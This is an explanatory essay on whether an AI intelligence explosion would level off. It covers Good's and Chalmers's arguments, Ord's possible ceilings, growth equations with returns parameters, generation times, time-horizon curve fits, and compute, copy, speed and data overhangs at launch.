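# Do intelligence explosions saturate? What is used up at the start, how hard improvement becomes, and where the ceiling lies

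## What does it mean for an intelligence explosion to saturate?

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI. People build a system that is good at AI research, that system helps build a better one, which helps build one better still, and progress speeds up. Small parts of this are already happening. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) lists AI systems that have found faster ways to multiply matrices, helped write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve existing ones.

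Hardly anyone expects an intelligence explosion to keep accelerating forever. In some of the equations researchers use to model it, capability becomes infinite in a finite time, but Ord is not sure that anyone in the field takes this literally. Researchers usually expect an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at the top. Growth *saturates* when it flattens out towards a fixed value, called its *ceiling*.

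### Good's argument and the step that repeats

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the original argument for an explosion. In full, it runs like this:

1. Suppose there is a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Good called it an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
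3. So this machine can design better machines than people can. People designed it, so it can design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine is in the same position as the old one, and so is the one after that.

Good's famous passage goes straight from the third step to the explosion. Ord calls the fourth step implicit. Good came closest to stating it in the chapter's abstract, where he wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines.

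Yet the argument depends mostly on the fourth step, because a machine that can build one better machine might still be unable to start a long series of them. Let AI₀ be the original designer, AI₁ the first machine more intelligent than both its designer and every human, and δ the gap in intelligence between AI₀ and AI₁. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) assumes that, for *every* n from 1 upwards, AIₙ will build an AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent by at least δ, unless something like a disaster or a decision not to build prevents it. Because the premise covers every n, the improvement can repeat endlessly. To support the premise, Chalmers needs what he calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regards this as the most crucial assumption in the argument.

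Without the fixed gap, intelligence could keep improving forever and still stay below a low ceiling. Chalmers describes a case in which a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in this series is more intelligent than its maker, but multiplied together, the gains never raise intelligence more than about 21% above the starting point.

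On the other hand, Good's conclusion doesn't need endless improvement, so a ceiling is an objection to it only if the ceiling is low. Chalmers points out that if superintelligence (intelligence far beyond any human's) takes, say, a hundredfold increase, then the premise only has to hold until that increase is reached. At a steady 10% per round, that takes 49 rounds. Even if improvement stopped in round 50, Good would still have been right that machines would far surpass human intelligence.

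### Some terms

*Recursive self-improvement* is the loop in which each AI system helps to make a better version of itself or a better successor. Ord uses the phrase broadly, and it is useful to follow him: it covers cases where people still do nearly all the work, and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. *Launch* is the moment when a system able to do AI research without people first runs. An *overhang* is a stock of computing power, data or known methods that is available at launch but not yet in use. If a company's first such system occupies a tenth of its chips and the rest stand idle, the idle chips are overhang, and the company can put more copies on them straight away. (Some sceptics think that very little will be left over by then.)

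An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten, so three of them make a factor of a thousand. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that a quantity growing by 2% a year takes almost 350 years to increase that much, while one that doubles every two years takes twenty years.

*Capability* means different things in different models of the loop, such as skill at research or the amount of work done per unit of computing. The choice of measure can change the shape of the curve. Ord gives the example of computer chess, which has improved in a roughly straight line on the Elo rating scale. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

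If a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. But other changes of measure can turn unlimited growth into growth with a ceiling. For example, as a system's share of correct answers approaches its maximum of 100%, the average time between its mistakes grows without limit. A claim that capability will saturate therefore has to specify how capability is measured.

### Levelling off, slowing down, waiting

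People often run together three quite different ways for fast growth to end.

Growth can level off, and Thorstad's example is world population. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a well-known 1960 model it reached infinity in 2026. In the 2019 United Nations projection that Thorstad cites, it flattens out at around 11 billion by 2100. If that projection holds, this will be saturation in the proper sense, because the population will approach a number and not pass it.

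Growth can also slow down without ever stopping. Suppose that capability grows with the square root of time and that reaching the present level took ten years. Counting from now, doubling that level would take 30 years, and a tenfold increase would take 990. Progress this slow may look like a plateau to anyone waiting for the next improvement, but no level is permanently out of reach. Ord notes that the standard economic models of the loop behave this way because they represent diminishing returns in a mathematical form that can slow growth but can't, by itself, halt it. He considers this a by-product of a simple equation and says that more flexible ones easily produce ceilings. The absence of a ceiling in the standard models is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

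Finally, one slow input can hold up the whole process. Thorstad points out that if nine tenths of a process can go faster and the rest can't, the whole can become at most ten times faster. If a round of self-improvement takes nine months of thinking and one month of waiting for new chips, making the thinking instantaneous still leaves a round of one month. But the rounds can continue, so the bottleneck limits the pace of improvement without limiting how high it goes. Ord similarly argues that even if rounds can't get shorter than some minimum length, capability could still grow exponentially if each round multiplies it by a constant factor.

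This distinction is easy to miss. Thorstad argues in detail that a bottleneck would *slow* self-improvement, then writes in his summary that a single one would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. Both claims can be true if "explosion" means growth that keeps accelerating. But they don't imply that capability stops rising, or that it stops anywhere near the human level.

### Six places for a ceiling

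Where would a real ceiling come from? Ord lists six possibilities.

The highest ceiling is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to find out how the world is, and would struggle to predict a chaotic system such as the weather far ahead. It also wouldn't win every contest. For example, a flawless chess player with only a king can't beat an opponent with a full set of pieces.

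The next limit is on intelligence per unit of resource. Even with the best possible machines and programs, a mind confined to the solar system would have the energy of only one star out of some 200 billion in the galaxy. If using the energy of many stars would make it more intelligent, reaching that level would take a very long time, because expansion beyond the solar system is slow.

A ceiling could also be specific to one type of hardware or algorithm. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows for the same resources. Likewise, the best possible neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI, may be much less intelligent than the best possible program of any kind with the same computing power.

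Training data could also be a limit. Much of what people know is never put into words or makes sense only in context, such as how clay should feel on the wheel or which office rules everybody ignores. A very intelligent system could still lack such knowledge because it has nothing to learn it from.

Ord's last category is a catch-all for earlier limits, which come from the system that the process starts with. He gives no example there, but one from elsewhere in his paper fits. An AI agent usually works inside a scaffold, the surrounding software that gives it instructions, tools and memory. An agent that repeatedly redesigned its own scaffold, without changing the model inside, might make some improvements, but Ord thinks it very unlikely that the process would take off.

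Some of these ceilings are firmer than others. Nothing can lift a limit on intelligence itself, but a system that has got everything out of silicon might design a different kind of chip, and a system short of data might collect more. Whether a limit on chips or data ends the explosion or only interrupts it depends on what the loop can change and how long the change takes. Ord doesn't estimate how high any of the six ceilings is, but he warns that people sometimes assume an explosion would run all the way to the limits of intelligence, and then model the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational. If it stops earlier, the resulting systems could be much less impressive, and two explosions with different starting points might end at different levels.

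### Chalmers on what could go wrong

Ord asks where a successful loop would end. Sixteen years earlier, Chalmers asked what could prevent an explosion from happening at all. He called some of his answers *structural obstacles*, which come in three overlapping kinds.

Humans may already be at or near the upper limit of possible intelligence, which would leave no room for an explosion. Chalmers agrees that physics and the theory of computation may impose limits, but sees little reason to think that human minds are close to them, since it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the upper bound recently. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't help us choose between a ceiling at ten times the human level and one at a billion times.

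Or much greater intelligence may be possible, but people may not be intelligent enough to build anything more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers calls this a failure of takeoff. He answers that people can probably learn to emulate physical systems, including brains, and then improve on them, and that almost every program ever written has turned out to be improvable. He also considers whether designers might get stuck on a local peak, where every small change makes the system worse. He replies that a mind can be changed in an enormous number of ways, and that designers can spot a promising design that is quite different from the current one and jump to it rather than move in small steps.

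Of the three obstacles, Chalmers takes diminishing returns most seriously, as in the series of 10%, 5% and 2.5%. But he thinks the gains could just as well grow, since a 10% improvement in the relevant abilities might bring all sorts of breakthroughs. He argues that Alan Turing's design ability was relatively close to an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. He adds that even if the gains in intelligence peter out, a modest gain combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects.

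Thorstad is unimpressed by the Turing example, and he has a point. It is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still there to make, and a sceptic can happily grant that returns were high *then*. What the argument needs is high returns through many rounds of self-improvement. Thorstad also objects that Chalmers slides from intelligence to skill at design. Plenty of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. None of this shows that returns will fall quickly. It does leave the proportionality thesis with very little evidence behind it. (Chalmers, for his part, thought that if anything stopped an explosion it would most likely be a lack of will, with people or machines choosing not to build the next system.)

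### Three questions

Saturation raises three separate questions: whether there is a ceiling, what the loop runs out of first, and how far above human level it stops.

Chalmers and Thorstad both accept that physical limits would eventually constrain the loop, but they disagree about how far it would get. Chalmers thinks it might push intelligence to the limits of what is physically possible, far beyond human capacity, while Thorstad doubts that it would get even a few orders of magnitude above the average human. The height of a ceiling also doesn't reveal its cause. If a loop stops at three times human skill because it lacks data, it may start again when somebody supplies the data, but not if it stops there because no better mind is possible.

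Suppose a good human researcher scores 1 on research skill, and a system that makes twice as much progress in a day scores 2. In one hypothetical world, the loop levels off at 2. A company running a hundred thousand copies has the equivalent of two hundred thousand good researchers, which would change a great deal, but each copy does only the work of two good researchers. In another, the loop levels off at a million, and a single copy does a year of one good researcher's work in about half a minute.

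Both worlds have a ceiling, one at 2 times human skill and the other at a million times. If each round brought a 10% gain right up to the end, the loop would reach the ceiling in eight rounds in the first world and 145 in the second. A forecaster who ignored the ceiling would go wrong almost at once in the first world, but could be right for most of six orders of magnitude in the second. If superintelligence means a hundred times human skill, the loop falls short of it by a factor of fifty in the first world and exceeds it by a factor of ten thousand in the second.

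## When does a self-improvement loop run away, slow down or stop?

Most mathematical models of the loop start from one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is capability, and the left-hand side is how fast it rises. The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent r, the returns parameter, measures how strongly current capability speeds up further gains. If r is 0, capability makes no difference to the speed of progress. If r is 1, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, and if r is 2, it improves four times as fast.

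Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. For r = 1 the solution is e^t, and for every other r it is (1 + (1 − r)t)^(1/(1 − r)). All the curves set off at the same speed, but they don't stay together for long:

| r | A after t years | Time to reach 100 | Time to reach 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | √(1 + 2t) | 5,000 years | 500 billion years |
| 0 | 1 + t | 99 years | 1 million years |
| ½ | (1 + t/2)² | 18 years | 1,998 years |
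| 1 | e^t | 4.6 years | 13.8 years |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 361 days | half a minute short of a year |

Each time A doubles, the time needed for the next doubling changes by a factor of 2^(1 − r). For r = ½, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. For r = 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. For r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes six months, the next three months, then six weeks, and infinitely many fit into a single year. The curve is a hyperbola with a vertical asymptote at the end of that year, by which time A has passed every finite level. The 1960 model of world population was a hyperbola of this kind, and it put the moment of infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026 (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *The Singularity Has a Distribution*).

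Small differences in r around 1 have enormous effects. After ten years, A is infinite if r = 1.1 but 1,024 if r = 0.9. Ord warns that our measurements of intelligence are much too rough to tell such cases apart.

### Where r comes from

Several recent models take r from a theory of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Its central equation is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

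where L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The other two letters describe two ways in which research gets less rewarding.

λ measures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.7, they make only 1.6 times as much, because some of them do the same work or get in one another's way.

β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. People find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more work. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β. Any β above zero is therefore enough to rule out exponential growth, unless the number of researchers keeps rising. In Jones's own model it does rise, because better technology supports a larger population.

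AI offers a much quicker way to get more researchers. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of capability that a given amount of computing yields, and let C be the computing power available for research. If AI systems do all the research, the workforce is C times A, since more efficient software lets more AI researchers run on the same chips. Put CA in place of L, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

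If C stays fixed, this is the equation we started with, and r = 1 + λ − β.

The outcome depends on which is larger, λ or β. Doubling software efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also uses up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.4, each doubling raises the growth rate by 23%, r is 1.3, and the loop runs away. If β is 1 instead, each doubling lowers the growth rate by 19%, r is 0.7, and the loop slows down.

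Ord points out that because A is efficiency here, this is strictly a model of a labour explosion, in which the number of AI researchers rises rapidly but none of them has to become more intelligent. He treats it as something like a lower bound, since the systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. The best-developed models therefore give very little information about how far above human skill a single system would get.

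### Diminishing returns don't make a ceiling

Diminishing returns of this kind can slow growth but never halt it, because the speed of progress, kA^r, is above zero at every finite level. The time needed to reach a given level is the sum of 1/(kA^r) over all the levels on the way there, which is finite whatever r is. In one of the extreme cases Ord lists, the speed of progress falls exponentially as A rises, and A still keeps growing like the logarithm of time.

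Growth can be so slow that it is practically the same as hitting a ceiling. In one of Ord's examples, r = −999. With the same starting conditions as in the table above, the first doubling would take about 10^298 years.

To get a true ceiling, a modeller has to add a term. The simplest choice turns exponential growth into *logistic* growth:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

K is the ceiling. The new term reduces growth by 1% when A is a hundredth of K, by half when A is half of K, and to zero when A reaches K. Faster kinds of growth can be limited in the same way, by subtracting a term that starts out tiny and eventually cancels the growth. Ord suggests two things that such a term could stand for. The system may be running out of room for improvement as it gets close to perfect, or it may be straining under its own size and complexity. In the second case, growth could stop far short of the best possible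 design.

### How early would the ceiling show?

Suppose A starts at 1 and at first doubles every year. Compare a pure exponential with two logistic curves, one with a ceiling of 1,000 and one with a ceiling of 10,000:

| Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 91 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 909 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 5,000 |

When the exponential reaches 100, after more than six and a half years, the two logistic curves are at 91 and 99. Their ceilings differ by a factor of ten, but their values differ by only 8%, and any real measure of AI capability has errors larger than that. The curve with the lower ceiling reaches 100 eight weeks after the exponential does, and the other reaches it five days after. The lower ceiling only becomes obvious about three years later, when its curve is halfway to it.

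AI models' time horizons are a current example. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a person needs for the task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had found that horizons grow exponentially, and that an S-curve fitted to the data would not start to bend until far in the future. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted their own S-curve to the 15 leading models in METR's data, the newest from November 2025. Their curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down, was 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

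The S-curve also had a much smaller average error than METR's exponential. But the comparison isn't fair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, because they fitted their curve to the horizons, whereas METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. They say the data alone can't rule out either shape, and that continued exponential growth is plausible too.

Their S-curve implied that horizons would level off at about twice their June 2025 level, because a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. By May 2026 METR was reporting a horizon of at least 16 hours, which is far above that ceiling and the most its current tasks can measure. This is evidence against their estimate of the ceiling, but there could still be a higher one, since one can fit a new S-curve with a higher ceiling to the longer series.

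Ge and colleagues also model overall capability as the product of several technologies, each with its own S-curve. They apply this to two technologies, the basic language model and the newer training that teaches it to reason step by step. When one technology flattens out, the next is in its steep phase, so the product can look exponential for a long time. The product levels off only after the last technology does. The essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a similar pattern in the aircraft speed record, which passed through three or four generations of engine. Each kind of engine improved until it neared its limits, and then a better kind replaced it. The last kind, the ramjet, topped out at about 3,500 km/h, and the record has stood since because nobody had enough reason to build the next kind.

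So data from the early part of one S-curve leave two things open: where that curve will flatten, and whether another will follow it.

It is hard enough to tell whether growth is accelerating at all. Li and colleagues treat progress as a series of separate ideas that arrive at random times, and they give an imaginary observer every advantage. The observer sees each idea as it arrives, knows the starting rate, and knows how strong the acceleration would be if there were any. Suppose that each idea doubles capability and that r is about 1.39, the value they use for illustration. To tell acceleration from steady exponential growth with an error rate of 5%, the observer needs roughly eight ideas, going by their approximate formula. By then nearly nine tenths of the expected time to the asymptote has gone. (With smaller and more frequent ideas, the observer can tell sooner.)

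### Shrinking gains

People had argued about diminishing returns long before anyone fitted curves to time horizons. The computer scientist Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, observes that AI projects tend to make quick gains at the start and then run into great difficulty. Like Chalmers, he gives an example in which each gain is half the last. In his version, the system never gets beyond double its original intelligence:

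1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 2

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied with a different series:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... = ∞

If the gains follow the harmonic series (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on), they also shrink, but their running total eventually passes any number, so shrinking gains don't imply a ceiling.

Both are right about the mathematics, but neither series is much evidence about AI. Walsh's series closes half the remaining distance to 2 in each round, so assuming that the gains halve means assuming a ceiling. The height of that ceiling depends on the size of the first gain. If the first round takes the system from 1 to 11 and each later gain is half the one before, the system ends up near 21.

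Yampolskiy's series grows without limit, but very slowly. It takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 10^43 to pass 100. At one round per second, passing 100 would take far longer than the age of the universe. Yampolskiy also suggests that a system's discoveries might become more valuable as it improves, and concludes that undiminished returns are just as possible as diminished ones. But he gives no evidence that the two are equally likely, whereas Walsh at least appeals to the record of past AI projects.

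Whether the total gain has a limit depends on how quickly yearly gains shrink. In the standard equation, yearly gains shrink when r is below zero, but always slowly enough that their sum grows without limit. So the economists' models support Yampolskiy's view, and this result comes from the form of their equation.

### The time it takes to go round

Both series count rounds but leave out how long each round takes. The differential equation has no rounds. It treats improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next one. But a new model can't help to build its successor until it finishes training. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time, and argues that it largely determines whether a vertical asymptote is possible.

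How fast a self-improvement loop grows depends on how long each round takes, as well as on the gain per round. The first nuclear reactor, which physicists started up in Chicago in December 1942, is an example. Yudkowsky (2013) describes it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late. If the reactor had reached the same 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, which is more than a thousand times faster for the same gain per round.

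Now take a loop with rounds. After any finite number of rounds, capability is still finite, however large the gains are. The only way for it to become infinite by a certain date is to fit infinitely many rounds in before that date. Ord proves that a vertical asymptote needs two things, and that together they are enough:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The gains add up without limit.

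A loop that fails one condition can't make up for it by far exceeding the other. If the generation times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each round multiplies A by 2^A, then A grows extremely fast, but there is no asymptote because the generation times have no finite total. If Yampolskiy's small gains instead come with generation times of 1 year, 1/4 of a year, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the times add up to about 1.64 years, and by then A has passed every finite level.

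In practice, generation times seem very unlikely to shrink towards zero. Redesigning a scaffold may take only seconds, but Ord doesn't expect that loop to get far on its own. Developing better training methods takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. AI might shorten all of these times a great deal, but each probably has a minimum above zero.

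A self-improvement loop can't reach infinite speed in a finite time if each doubling takes some minimum time. Ord borrows a toy model from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the chips that they improve. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, the chips are only 64 times as fast after four years as at the start. Their speed then doubles every month, or grows by a factor of about 4,000 a year.

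The asymptote is gone, but growth is still exponential and very fast. If the factor by which each round multiplies A keeps rising, growth can stay faster than any exponential and still never reach infinity. Li and colleagues show this for the Jones equation with a fixed delay before new AI labour becomes available. Any delay, however short, removes the asymptote. (They use r to mean λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when 1 + λ − β is.) With a delay of three months and λ/β at 1.386, the *logarithm* of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a system at 100 would be at 10,000 after one doubling period and at 100 million after two. Their proof wouldn't apply if the loop also had some instantaneous feedback.

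An accelerating growth rate doesn't imply that a measure will become infinite at a finite date. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If this pattern continued forever, the measure would still be finite on every date.

### Ord's phases

Ord sketches how an explosion might go if there is both a floor on generation times and a ceiling on capability. At first, people do all the research and capability grows exponentially at its ordinary pace. Then AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall towards machine speed, and the growth rate climbs. This is the only phase in which growth is faster than exponential. It ends when generation times can't fall much further, and capability then grows exponentially again, at a much higher rate. Finally, growth slows and capability levels off as it approaches the ceiling.

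If he is right, the growth rate stops rising first, and capability itself stops rising later. A hyperbola might fit the second phase well but be useless afterwards. An observer who saw the growth rate stop rising might conclude that capability was close to its ceiling, when most of the increase was still to come.

The sketch has no numbers, and it assumes that each round improves A by a constant factor. If the ceiling is low, there might be hardly any fast exponential growth before growth levels off. The sketch is also not a forecast that an explosion will occur. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded in July, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause one, though he stressed the "probably".

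### It depends what you measure

The value of r can depend on how we measure A, though everything so far has assumed that A is a definite quantity. In the chess example, a gap of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of ten to one. A program that gains 50 points a year has an r of 0 if A is its rating, but an r of 1 if A is its odds against a fixed opponent, which grow by a third each year. Walsh makes the same point about intelligence in general.

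Switching to a logarithmic scale can't remove a vertical asymptote. Ord concludes that for many purposes we don't need to choose between a measure and its logarithm.

But this breaks down when one measure has a maximum and the other doesn't. Suppose a system's accuracy on some set of tasks rises by ten percentage points a month, from zero. After nine months it gets 90% right, so it fails once in every 10 tasks. Two weeks later it gets 95% right and fails once in 20. At the end of the tenth month it never fails, so the average number of tasks between failures is infinite. Accuracy rose steadily, while that average followed the r = 2 hyperbola from the start of this section, with ten months in place of a year. The explosion came from the choice of measure, so it didn't require anything impossible.

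METR's time horizon has the same problem. In the formula that METR (2026) uses, the odds that a model succeeds at a task of length t are (h/t)^β, where h is the model's horizon and β (a different β from Jones's) measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An infinite h would mean certain success at tasks of every length. Ord notes that this would still mean perfect reliability only at the kinds of computer work in the test. The system might be worse than people at learning on the job or having original ideas, and another system might do the same work with far less compute.

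A horizon can reach infinity even more easily if it is defined relative to human performance. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses such a horizon. It becomes infinite when a model's success rate falls with task length at the same rate as people's, which does not require extraordinary ability.

The measure that matters for a self-improvement loop is the one that feeds back into the speed of AI research. Time horizons and times between failures are probably the wrong kind of measure. As Ord says, they measure duration, and a system that can work for a very long time without a mistake doesn't necessarily finish the next round of improvement any sooner.

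## What could already be used up when the first capable system starts?

In the equations of the last section, there is always something left to improve. Some sceptics doubt this. The first system able to do AI research without people will take an enormous effort to build, and they suspect that by then the developers will have run through every quick way of making AI more capable. The argument goes like this:

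1. An intelligence explosion needs some means of gaining a lot of capability quickly, such as more chips, more copies, faster thinking, more data or better algorithms.
2. Developers will already have used every such means to reach launch.
3. So at launch, little will be left to drive further growth.

The second premise is stronger than it looks. If a company could have reached launch sooner by buying twice as many chips, or by adopting a trick everyone in the field knew, it or a competitor probably would have. So the first capable system is likely to be huge and expensive, and to use every well-known trick already.

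But developers can use a resource without using it up. A training run occupies chips for a few months, and then they are free again. Developers also stop looking for improvements long before they have found them all. Suppose an engineer could make training 1% faster with six months of work. If she has something better to do, the improvement will still be available at launch, and a system that costs a fraction of her salary can make it. Premise 2 covers only what was worth doing when people did the research, not the system's own labour, which didn't exist before launch.

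It would also be a coincidence for everything to run out at once. Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, argues that laboratories are unlikely to have hit the limits on scientific talent and the speed of experiments at the same time, and notes that companies complain about scarce and expensive researchers but not about nature being too slow. The coincidence is a little less odd than he suggests, because a sensible company spends its next dollar wherever it buys the most, and so tends to push all its inputs to the point where further gains cost about the same. But a company can reach that point long before the gains run out.

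An explosion also doesn't need a stock of unused resources. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that starts with a single AI researcher, who uses all the chips and writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so two researchers fit on the same chips. If each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many fit into eight months. If each takes three times as many instead, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months, 4.5 months and so on, and progress keeps slowing. Neither case has any overhang. Starting with a thousand researchers would make both a thousand times faster, but the second would still slow down.

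The same is true of the equation from Jones's growth theory, in which computing power multiplies the speed of progress by C^λ and has no effect on r. Spare chips therefore affect how fast the loop starts, while the supply of new ideas determines whether it speeds up or slows down. Evidence that every chip is busy doesn't prove that growth will stop, though the starting speed can matter a great deal in practice.

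### Chips

The forum post *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* predicts a large compute overhang, because training a language model takes several orders of magnitude more compute than running one copy of it.

The biggest clusters can therefore be used up for training but not for running the system. Suppose a company trains its first capable system on every chip it has. When training ends, it has plenty of chips to run the system. But if the next improvement requires training a larger model, the company may have to wait for more chips or accept a longer training run.

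The room left for larger training runs depends on when launch comes. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, an older forecast, estimated that the 1 to 5 gigawatt data centres companies were already discussing could support training runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 operations by 2030. That is 500 to 15,000 times the compute probably used to train GPT-4. If launch takes 10^27 operations, data centres of this size could support a run 10 to 300 times larger, but if it takes 3 × 10^29, they leave no room for a larger one. Ord said in his interview with Wiblin that human-level general AI could easily be more than a decade away, in which case today's plans will be out of date by launch.

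After that, the loop has to produce its own chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, designs better chips, or (with robots) builds more chip factories. The delays get longer in that order, from about three months to train a new leading model, to many months to replace the stock of chips with a better design, to years to build a new factory. From the growth of Nvidia's sales, they estimate that making as many AI chips as already exist would take about a year.

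A company that launches with every chip in use would therefore face a delay rather than a ceiling.

### Copies

Nobody can copy a skilled human researcher, but anyone with enough chips can copy an AI system. The number of copies that fit on the training chips is

copies = operations in the training run ÷ (seconds of training × operations per second for each copy)

Take a training run of 10^27 operations over 100 days. (All of these figures are purely illustrative.) A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the chips do about 1.2 × 10^20 operations a second. The rest depends on how much each copy needs:

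| Operations per second for each copy | Copies at launch | Time until 116,000 copies fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 1.2 million | already there |
| 10^15 | 116,000 | already there |
| 10^17 | 1,160 | 3.3 years |
| 10^19 | 12 | 6.6 years |

In the last column, the chips stay the same and the compute needed to run a copy halves every six months, Forethought's rough estimate of the recent pace of software progress. The calculation also assumes that chips are as efficient at running a model as at training it, but they are usually less efficient. During training, a model can process a long text all at once. When it runs, it has to write one word at a time, and the chips spend much of that time fetching numbers from memory.

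The top two rows are guesses at how much computing the human brain does. A commenter on the forum post *Counting AGIs* thinks 10^14 is a better guess than 10^15, which alone makes a tenfold difference. The comments also mention a 2022 estimate by the researcher Holden Karnofsky that the computing power used to create the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies for a year. Running that many copies at 10^14 operations a second would require as much computing as a training run of about 10^30 operations, a thousand times larger than the one in the table.

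The number of copies differs by a factor of about ten thousand between the second row and the last. With a λ of 0.7, as in the last section, the larger number would make progress about 630 times as fast. If the copies did all the work, a dozen would need more than fifty years to do what 116,000 could do in a month. In reality, a company with a dozen copies would keep its human researchers, and launch would hardly change the pace of its work.

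Eth and Davidson support the row with more copies. They estimated in 2025 that the computing power used to train a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second, and that within a few years the figure would be many millions. The number rises because larger models usually get more training data. A model with ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), trained on ten times as much data, takes a hundred times as much computation to train but only ten times as much to run. If both training runs take equally long, the larger model therefore needs a hundred times as many chips, which can run ten times as many copies.

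By comparison, they put the number of people doing AI software research at perhaps hundreds of thousands, most of whom don't work on the most advanced systems. They guess that with millions of automated researchers, software efficiency might double every month or two instead of every six months. Davidson had suggested a larger speedup in his 2023 *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, where he said that software progress might become ten times faster once AI could fully automate AI research, though he warned that bottlenecks might prevent this.

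These counts come from models that couldn't yet replace the researchers, and the first model that can may need to think for a very long time. Eth and Davidson point out that if a system has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. They also note that recent "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, do much better when they get much more computing power for each task. If companies reach launch by increasing this thinking time as far as they can afford, much of the overhang in copies will be gone, and the lower rows of the table will be closer to the truth.

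It may not be gone for long, however. Forethought cites an informal analysis in which the cost of running models of equal performance had halved about every 3.6 months since November 2021, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. At this rate, the twelve copies would become 116,000 in four years rather than 6.6 years. Loosemore reached a similar conclusion long before there were language models. If the first system needs a supercomputer, he wrote, people might build hundreds of such machines in a couple of years but not a million, and the explosion would start slowly. He expected falling hardware costs to remove this limit.

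### Speed

A system could also get more done by thinking faster, and most of Loosemore's case rests on this. In a machine that copied the brain's workings at the brain's own pace, signals would pass about once every millisecond, and electronics can signal far faster. He regards a thousandfold speed-up as conservative, and argues that it would count as an intelligence explosion even if the quality of thought stayed the same.

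Today's language models have already used up some of their speed advantage over people. A model can write ten words a second, several times faster than anyone types, but if it has to write thousands of words to settle what a person sees at a glance, it is slower than the person at that task. Developers can trade speed for ability, and a company in a hurry to launch will do so. The first capable system could therefore easily be slower than a person at some of its work.

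After launch, the company could run fewer copies at higher speed. In principle, the chips that run 116,000 copies at human speed could run 1,160 copies at a hundred times human speed. This would speed up progress, because when λ is 0.7, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only 25 times as fast, since they duplicate one another's work. Running the same researchers a hundred times faster makes progress a hundred times as fast, unless experiments hold them up. But a model can't write the next word before it has the previous one, so extra chips speed up a single copy only up to a point. Beyond that, more speed requires different chips or different software.

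### Data

Human writing is the best example of a resource that could already be used up when the first capable system starts. By then, developers will probably have trained on most of the good text they can get, and a text, unlike a chip, is less useful the second time they use it. Davidson and colleagues expect chip research to be harder to automate than AI software, partly because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice, which leaves less data to train on.

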